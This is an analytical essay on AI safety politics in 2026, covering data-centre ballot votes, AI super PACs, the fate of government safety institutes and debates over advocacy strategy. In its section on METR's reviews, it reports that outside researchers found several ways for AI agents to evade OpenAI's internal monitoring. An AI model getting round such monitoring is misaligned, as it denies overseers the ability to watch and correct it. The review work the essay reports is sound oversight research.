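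Voters did decide directly on data centres, the buildings that house AI systems. On the same day, ten states held votes on 41 local data-centre measures, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio held 21 of the votes. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them entirely. A Wisconsin community now requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The side that wanted restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

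The record of 40 out of 41 overstates national agreement, because such votes are most likely where residents are already angry. But polls also found strong opposition elsewhere. In an October survey by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, did not want a data centre in their community.

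Trapnell lists voters' worries as water and electricity use, noise, land use and strain on local grids. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds electricity costs and local control. None of these worries is about losing control of AI or someone using it to build a weapon. A town that bans a data centre may slow the industry a little, but the company can build in another town and train the same model there, without any new safety test.

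The measures are therefore contested wins for residents, not for AI safety. They could still help AI safety groups by making legislators less willing to side with AI companies on any issue. But they could also fill legislators' agendas with electricity bills and zoning, leaving less room for AI safety.

### AI safety, electricity bills or party

Polls suggest that most voters cared more about other issues than about cryptocurrency or AI. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving only about three in ten for all other issues combined. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that NBC's exit polls also put the economy first and found that voters preferred Democrats on almost every subject.

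CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. These results are compatible with the AP's, because a voter can care about several issues but name only one as the most important. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway. Most Republicans who opposed data centres voted Republican, which suggests that party mattered more to them than this issue.

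NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic lead on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, which published the poll, has an interest in the result, and a lead on an issue doesn't show how many votes the issue changed.

The Ohio Senate race shows how hard it is to separate the causes of an election result. Brown ran advertisements against data centres from July and called Husted "the face of data centers". Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, credit his victory to his campaign on affordability. But Brown presented data centres as a reason for higher electricity bills, so voters who agreed with him were voting on both data centres and the cost of living. Democrats also won nearly everywhere that year, so he may have won without either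 issue.

There is much less evidence that voters acted on AI safety. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that Leading the Future and Public First had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertisements that largely avoided AI. Since the two richest groups seldom raised the issue, voters could hardly have been judging arguments about AI safety.

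Some campaigns did talk about AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Senate race in Michigan, wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a new federal agency to regulate AI. Manny Rutinel, who won in Colorado, had sponsored the country's first comprehensive state AI bill. Their victories show that a candidate can hold these positions and win a close race. But both were Democrats running against Republicans in a Democratic year, and El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and affordability.

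A Republican primary in Utah is a slightly better test because the candidates all belonged to the same party. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill, and Fiefia responded by openly criticising AI super PACs. He won his state Senate contest. In the same week, however, Representative Blake Moore survived a challenge from a rival who attacked him for declining to oppose a huge proposed data centre. Two races can't establish a pattern, but they show that a Republican could defy the industry and still win, and that anger about data centres was not always enough to unseat an incumbent.

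### Whether the Fairshake method works for AI

The day before the New York primary, Piper had predicted that Leading the Future would fail. She argued that Fairshake's method worked because few voters pay attention to cryptocurrency, so a politician who gives way to the industry avoids an expensive attack and loses almost no support. She wrote that AI was already becoming an issue that people cared about intensely, so giving way could lose a politician more votes than the industry's advertisements would.

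Her argument agrees with Culpepper's finding that business loses power as salience rises. The 2026 campaigns show how this can happen. On an issue that voters dislike, a super PAC gives the candidate it opposes something to campaign on. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" because of the industry's support. Leading the Future's behaviour is also consistent with the finding, since it didn't mention AI in its advertisements and avoided spending on competitive seats. In October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

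The evidence does not fit Piper's argument neatly. Bores lost, even if the attack helped make him famous. Fairshake lost in Ohio although cryptocurrency remained a minor issue for most people. Brown got around that by linking cryptocurrency to data centres, which supports Piper's argument, but the national swing explains his victory whether or not salience mattered.

If Piper is right, voters' opinions would also limit what Public First could buy, so it should not expect to frighten politicians with money either. Its advantage would come from holding a more popular position, which politicians who fear voters have a reason to adopt whether or not Public First has ever won a race.

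### Leicht's case against visible spending

Leicht thinks Public First's approach can do active harm. When one network endorses a candidate, the other gains by defeating that candidate, because the loss would deny its rival an ally in Congress and a victory to publicize. So each follows the other into the same districts. An opponent may be able to undermine the spending without matching it, just by drawing attention to the money. Leicht adds that many early donors were unhappy that their money drove up advertising prices and enriched campaign staff.

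His more serious complaint is that AI money tends to turn any race it enters into one about AI, which scares politicians away from the subject. He writes that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take positions on AI. Politicians who stay silent to avoid both networks may not help either one.

Leicht names no members who kept quiet for this reason, and it is hard to count people who stay silent. El-Sayed, Rutinel and the members of Congress who published strict AI bills after the election evidently did not keep quiet. But most of them were Democrats. The fight may instead have discouraged Republicans, whose votes a federal law will need.

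He reports a counterargument from campaign staff, who say that ignoring the attack on Bores would have let Leading the Future claim it could end the career of anyone its donors disliked. Fairshake gained that reputation in 2024, when it faced no comparable network of opponents, from three races whose outcomes had other likely causes. Leading the Future beat Bores but did not gain the same reputation. This is the best argument for Public First's spending, and it does not depend on Bores winning.

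Supporters of a single large network also argue that Democrats will drive technology regulation, and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. They conclude that a donor should put everything behind one strategy those groups can accept. Leicht replies that this overestimates what more money can do. He argues that money can help develop a message politicians are willing to repeat, but that once they have adopted it, further millions mostly go into trying to win elections. He points to a New York primary in which $19 million could not elect a charismatic candidate.

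He would prefer many separate groups with different politics. A conservative who cares about AI safety would then not have to take money from a network that also funds progressives, and opponents would have no single target. This might well reach more politicians, particularly Republicans, but it would do less to deter attacks. A dozen small groups would have found it harder to answer $8 million of advertisements in one Manhattan primary, and Leading the Future would have had less reason to stop after that race.

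## How far AI safety's expert influence depends on political quiet

AI safety advocates had their greatest success with governments in 2023, about two years before Leading the Future and Public First existed, without having beaten a lobby or unseated anyone. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht attributes this to timing, because politicians had just become curious about AI, knew they did not understand it, and turned to experts who both explained it and warned them of its dangers. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met leading safety advocates repeatedly, and his government founded a national safety institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit.

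By late 2026 AI was no longer a quiet issue, and the measures from that period had fared very differently.

| Measure | Main opposition | What remained in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | Republicans, from the 2024 campaign | Almost nothing, since President Trump revoked it |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | The Trump administration, from 2025 | A small centre with a new name and no permanent leader |
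| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | No organised group | A working institute with a narrower mission |
| International summits, from 2023 | The United States, from 2025 | Meetings that give safety less attention |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | Industry, the French government and parties on the right | Binding rules, with little record of enforcement |
| Companies' voluntary commitments, 2023–24 | Nobody | Published safety frameworks, which two states have made compulsory |

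### The executive order and the institutes

Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents some control over industry, to make developers share details of potentially risky models. The 2024 Republican platform called the order "dangerous". It was one of nearly 80 Biden actions that Trump revoked within hours of taking office, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). Trump's replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Revoking Biden's order required no vote in Congress, so its supporters had no chance to defend it there.

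Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, called the safety institutes the main positive lesson of the period. A new institute imposes few burdens on companies, so it attracts little opposition while it builds expertise for later. Leicht also warned that the American institute was vulnerable because it drew some of its power from Biden's contested executive order. The institute survived the order's rescission because it had a separate legal foundation, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes.

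Both judgements look right. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would give the center a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center's director resigned a month later, after three months in the job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

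By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order Trump signed in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The centre has survived, but legislators and outside experts can't learn much from its tests if it doesn't publish the results.

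The British institute has done better, surviving a change of government in 2024. Leicht found later that year that Labour was mostly keeping the Conservatives' commitments on AI safety. In 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither main party had campaigned against the institute, so its survival shows only that expert influence can last when nobody attacks it.

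### Summits and European rules

Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called the early 2025 meeting in the same series the AI Action Summit. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recalls that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." She suggests that new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI may all have contributed to the shift. If so, advocates lost much of this influence without any lobby having to defeat them.

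Some of their concerns still appeared elsewhere. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie notes that a recent declaration by ministers from the G7, a group of rich democracies, included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It left out loss of control and gave more attention to child safety than to any other AI risk.

In the European Union, safety advocates wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Industry had far better access to officials. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. The advocates still got their rules into the Act without first winning a public fight, which is some evidence against the conditional version of the claim.

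But they did not get them quietly, because according to Leicht they sided with a broad civil-society coalition to stop the whole Act from failing at the last minute. Industry and parties on the right disliked many of that coalition's other demands, and he thought opponents would hold those demands against AI safety too. Insider advocates can therefore end up in politically damaging alliances even if they never organise voters.

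The delays the Commission proposed in late 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than general-purpose models. Enforcement of the code of practice for those models was due to start in August 2026. Segerie thinks the Commission may impose no meaningful penalties even on companies that plainly break the rules. He cites the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, which he says the Commission has barely enforced. Prohibition in the United States was also weakly enforced.

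### What companies promised

Voluntary commitments can't test whether expert influence survives opposition, because companies choose the terms. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Segerie cites ratings of companies' risk management by the group SaferAI, in which Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Companies could therefore improve a lot without new research, which supports his view that ideas are not the main thing missing.

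The published frameworks have lasted partly because California and New York turned them into legal duties. Companies had already made these promises, so California's SB 53 was easy for them to follow, and the law then made the promises harder to abandon. Both expert persuasion and a contested political win therefore helped the frameworks last.

### Government attention in 2026

The Trump administration took more interest in frontier AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. On 2 June Trump issued an order asking companies to let the government assess new frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft, which Mythos had partly inspired (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The new order is voluntary and deals mainly with cybersecurity. Officials finished a testing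 framework in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Mythos best explains the timing. Segerie accepts that the model, together with a meeting between Anthropic and the White House, may have raised political awareness of cyber risks more than all civil-society groups combined. But experts had been recommending government tests before release since 2023, so their advice probably influenced what officials did once Mythos had given officials a reason to act.

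On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", some of them run by outsiders and independent boards. He describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

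Those failures explain why the White House acted, but company interest better explains the accord's terms, since the signatories agreed to police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. Public anger may also have mattered, because the midterms were five weeks away, but it would explain the gathering of executives, staged as if for television, better than the light terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility".

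A week later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is therefore due around February 2027. None of these steps followed an election win by AI safety groups. Like Biden's order, they rest on presidential decisions and could be reversed as easily.

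### METR's reviews and Anthropic's delay

Outside experts had a more specific effect on OpenAI. In 2026 researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since started monitoring those training runs for its most capable models.

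This is a clear case of experts changing what a company does without the backing of a law or an election. But METR needs a company's permission to examine its internal workings, and the company can limit what METR sees, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because the safeguards were good. Anthropic has no legal duty to act on that finding.

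On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Basu calls him the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, so the simplest explanation is that he acted on his own beliefs. If that is right, the AI safety field influenced the delay by persuading people who went on to run a company, long before any election campaign.

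Anthropic's financial interest could favor either delaying or going ahead. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Delay costs Anthropic sales, but a serious accident could cost it much more. The decision also binds only Anthropic, so competitors can keep training while it waits.

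### The case for organised pressure

People who want more political pressure disagree about what kind. Jason Green-Lowe, whose count of researchers and advocates Segerie uses, thinks the main problem is that companies profit from releasing models too early while other people bear most of the risk. He argues that researchers already understand this problem well, so the field should move staff from research to advocacy. He wants bills with sponsors from both parties ready before a crisis.

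Segerie distinguishes changing what policymakers believe from using public pressure to penalize inaction. He thinks both matter but that the field has barely started changing beliefs, so he prioritizes conversations. He welcomes the super PACs' efforts but says they rarely reach the 100 to 1,000 people who decide AI policy.

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, wants public campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development. She expects such a strong demand to make insiders' requests look moderate. She also rejects waiting for a disaster to persuade people. As Segerie summarises her view, an event changes minds only if people already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, can quickly recognise it, and can see what to do next.

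The response to Mythos supports her view. Officials already understood hacking and had agencies to deal with it, so they acted on cybersecurity. When Segerie met ministerial staff in Europe, even those who took the cyber risk seriously did not look beyond it to other risks, and some asked whether the model was just hype.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, makes the most openly political argument. He told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress will legislate on AI whatever the AI safety field does, and that organised constituencies will decide what the laws contain. In his view, the field can never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres.

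His case is strongest on numbers. A March 2026 protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Yet an NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Very few people will turn out for AI safety, but many dislike AI for other reasons.

### Leicht's objections to a mass movement

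Leicht thinks a movement needs stable demands, whereas useful AI policy has to change with the technology. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would now be unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can point to deaths when they move from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners have no similarly visible measure to justify a new demand. He compares such a movement to the Brexit campaign, which united people around one aim but could not easily redirect them to another.

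This problem depends partly on what campaigners demand. A limit expressed as a number of calculations can go out of date within a few years, but a demand that a regulator be able to block dangerous models would not. Elmore also argues that campaigners only have to convey the purpose of a law, since legislators write the details.

Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. Transformer reports that in a 2025 survey by Seismic, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. The votes on data centres fit his prediction, because their supporters were worried mostly about local costs. The main AI safety bills in Congress in 2026 do not fit it, because so far they have concentrated on frontier models.

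His concern about credibility, which came up over the moratorium, is harder to test. He thinks that if AI safety funders build a movement, officials may dismiss even the support that would have existed without their funding. The public may also blame researchers for what protesters do. Studies of other movements suggest that radicals can help moderates when people can tell the two apart, but AI safety's research groups and campaigners often share funders, which may make them harder to distinguish.

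In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol-bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum over about two years, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Trump issued his order on frontier models less than two months later, so the White House was evidently still willing to accept some safety arguments. But the order was mostly about cybersecurity, and officials may not have connected it with the attack.

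The other case is smaller but more direct. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman as director of public engagement to reach ordinary people. It parted with him about two weeks later to protect its reputation, after clips surfaced in which he said people's proper reaction would be to burn down AI laboratories. He later said he regretted the remark.

Leicht does not want to return to the methods of 2023. He thinks politicians now believe they understand AI, and that they can easily find out which side an expert took on SB 1047. He argues that low-salience policymaking is still possible, but only for policies that demand little, because a demanding one gives a party a reason to start a public fight. He favours narrow groups with a credible constituency, such as Encode for young people. Both sides of this dispute think quiet expert advice is no longer enough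 to secure demanding rules, but disagree mainly about who should apply the pressure.

### Ignorance or disagreement

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators, thinks the main obstacle is that most politicians have never heard the argument about catastrophic risk, not that they can't be persuaded by it. If he is right, the field needs many more briefings and has little reason to frighten anyone.

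The best evidence for his view comes from Canada. Segerie reports that Samuel Buteau, working alone for ControlAI, persuaded a cross-party group of members of Parliament to sign a public statement, and that hearings on superintelligence followed. But signing a statement carries much less political risk than voting for a rule that companies oppose. The case shows that ignorance was an obstacle to getting politicians' attention, but it can't show that ignorance was the main obstacle to passing laws.

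Segerie's search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI also suggests ignorance, or at least silence. About a third of the submissions contained the word "cyber", and only one contained "takeover". A search for exact words can miss ideas phrased differently, though, and a reader who looked for the concept found that about 7% raised concerns like loss of control. Some groups also keep quiet on purpose. A joint submission from about ten groups named no specific risk, even though most of them took catastrophic risk seriously in private. Segerie's organisation declined to sign it because of that omission.

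Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, offers a rival explanation. After an AI summit in Delhi, he said that people in global policy circles had heard of human-level AI but considered it impolite to discuss. More briefings from the same experts would do little to change that, although Segerie points out that Ball changed some minds in Delhi.

Even when officials are willing to listen, one meeting may not persuade them. Segerie cites research on deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, personal conversations on voters' doorsteps. Ten minutes of conversation moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small shift. He concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since an official with no opinion on loss of control should be easier to move than a voter whose opinion is settled.

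### Whether AI safety has become partisan

Some people in the field argue that quiet work had already turned AI safety into a party issue, the outcome usually feared from public fights. Advocates persuaded Biden to act by executive order, which required no Republican support. Republicans then had a reason to oppose AI safety, on which they had taken few fixed positions. The Biden White House had kept Trump's earlier orders on AI, which suggests that the subject was less partisan before 2023.

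Leicht agrees that AI safety suffered from its association with Biden, and adds that Democrats did little to defend it. The association weakens the case for avoiding public fights, because it formed before AI safety had a large movement or a super PAC.

But Biden's signature can't be the only reason Trump revoked the order on AI safety. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, points out that Trump left in place another Biden order, on data centres and energy. He evidently also objected to what the safety order did. His opposition was not permanent, however. Seventeen months later he asked companies to let the government test their models, though he did not compel them as Biden had.

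Voters are less divided than these orders suggest. Opposition to local data centres crossed party lines in CBS News' midterm polling, and Seismic's ranking of concerns was similar across groups. Neither result measures support for safety rules, and voters who worry about AI may still trust only their own party to deal with it.

In Congress, how far the parties divide depends on what a bill would do. Seventeen Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium on state laws, and a Republican-led committee approved Obernolte's bill on the federal testing centre. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further and joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to have frontier systems tested for loss of control before release. The Republican administration was resisting such rules at the time. Yet only one Republican has backed any of the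 three strict bills of December 2026.

Segerie says that the number of members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control rose from a handful in early 2023 to 40 by mid-2026, doubling roughly every 5.5 months. But a rise from about five to 40 over that period means the number doubled about once a year. It still kept growing after Trump revoked Biden's order, so the partisan reaction did not stop members from discussing the subject. The reaction seems to have had more effect on which Republicans will publicly support binding rules.
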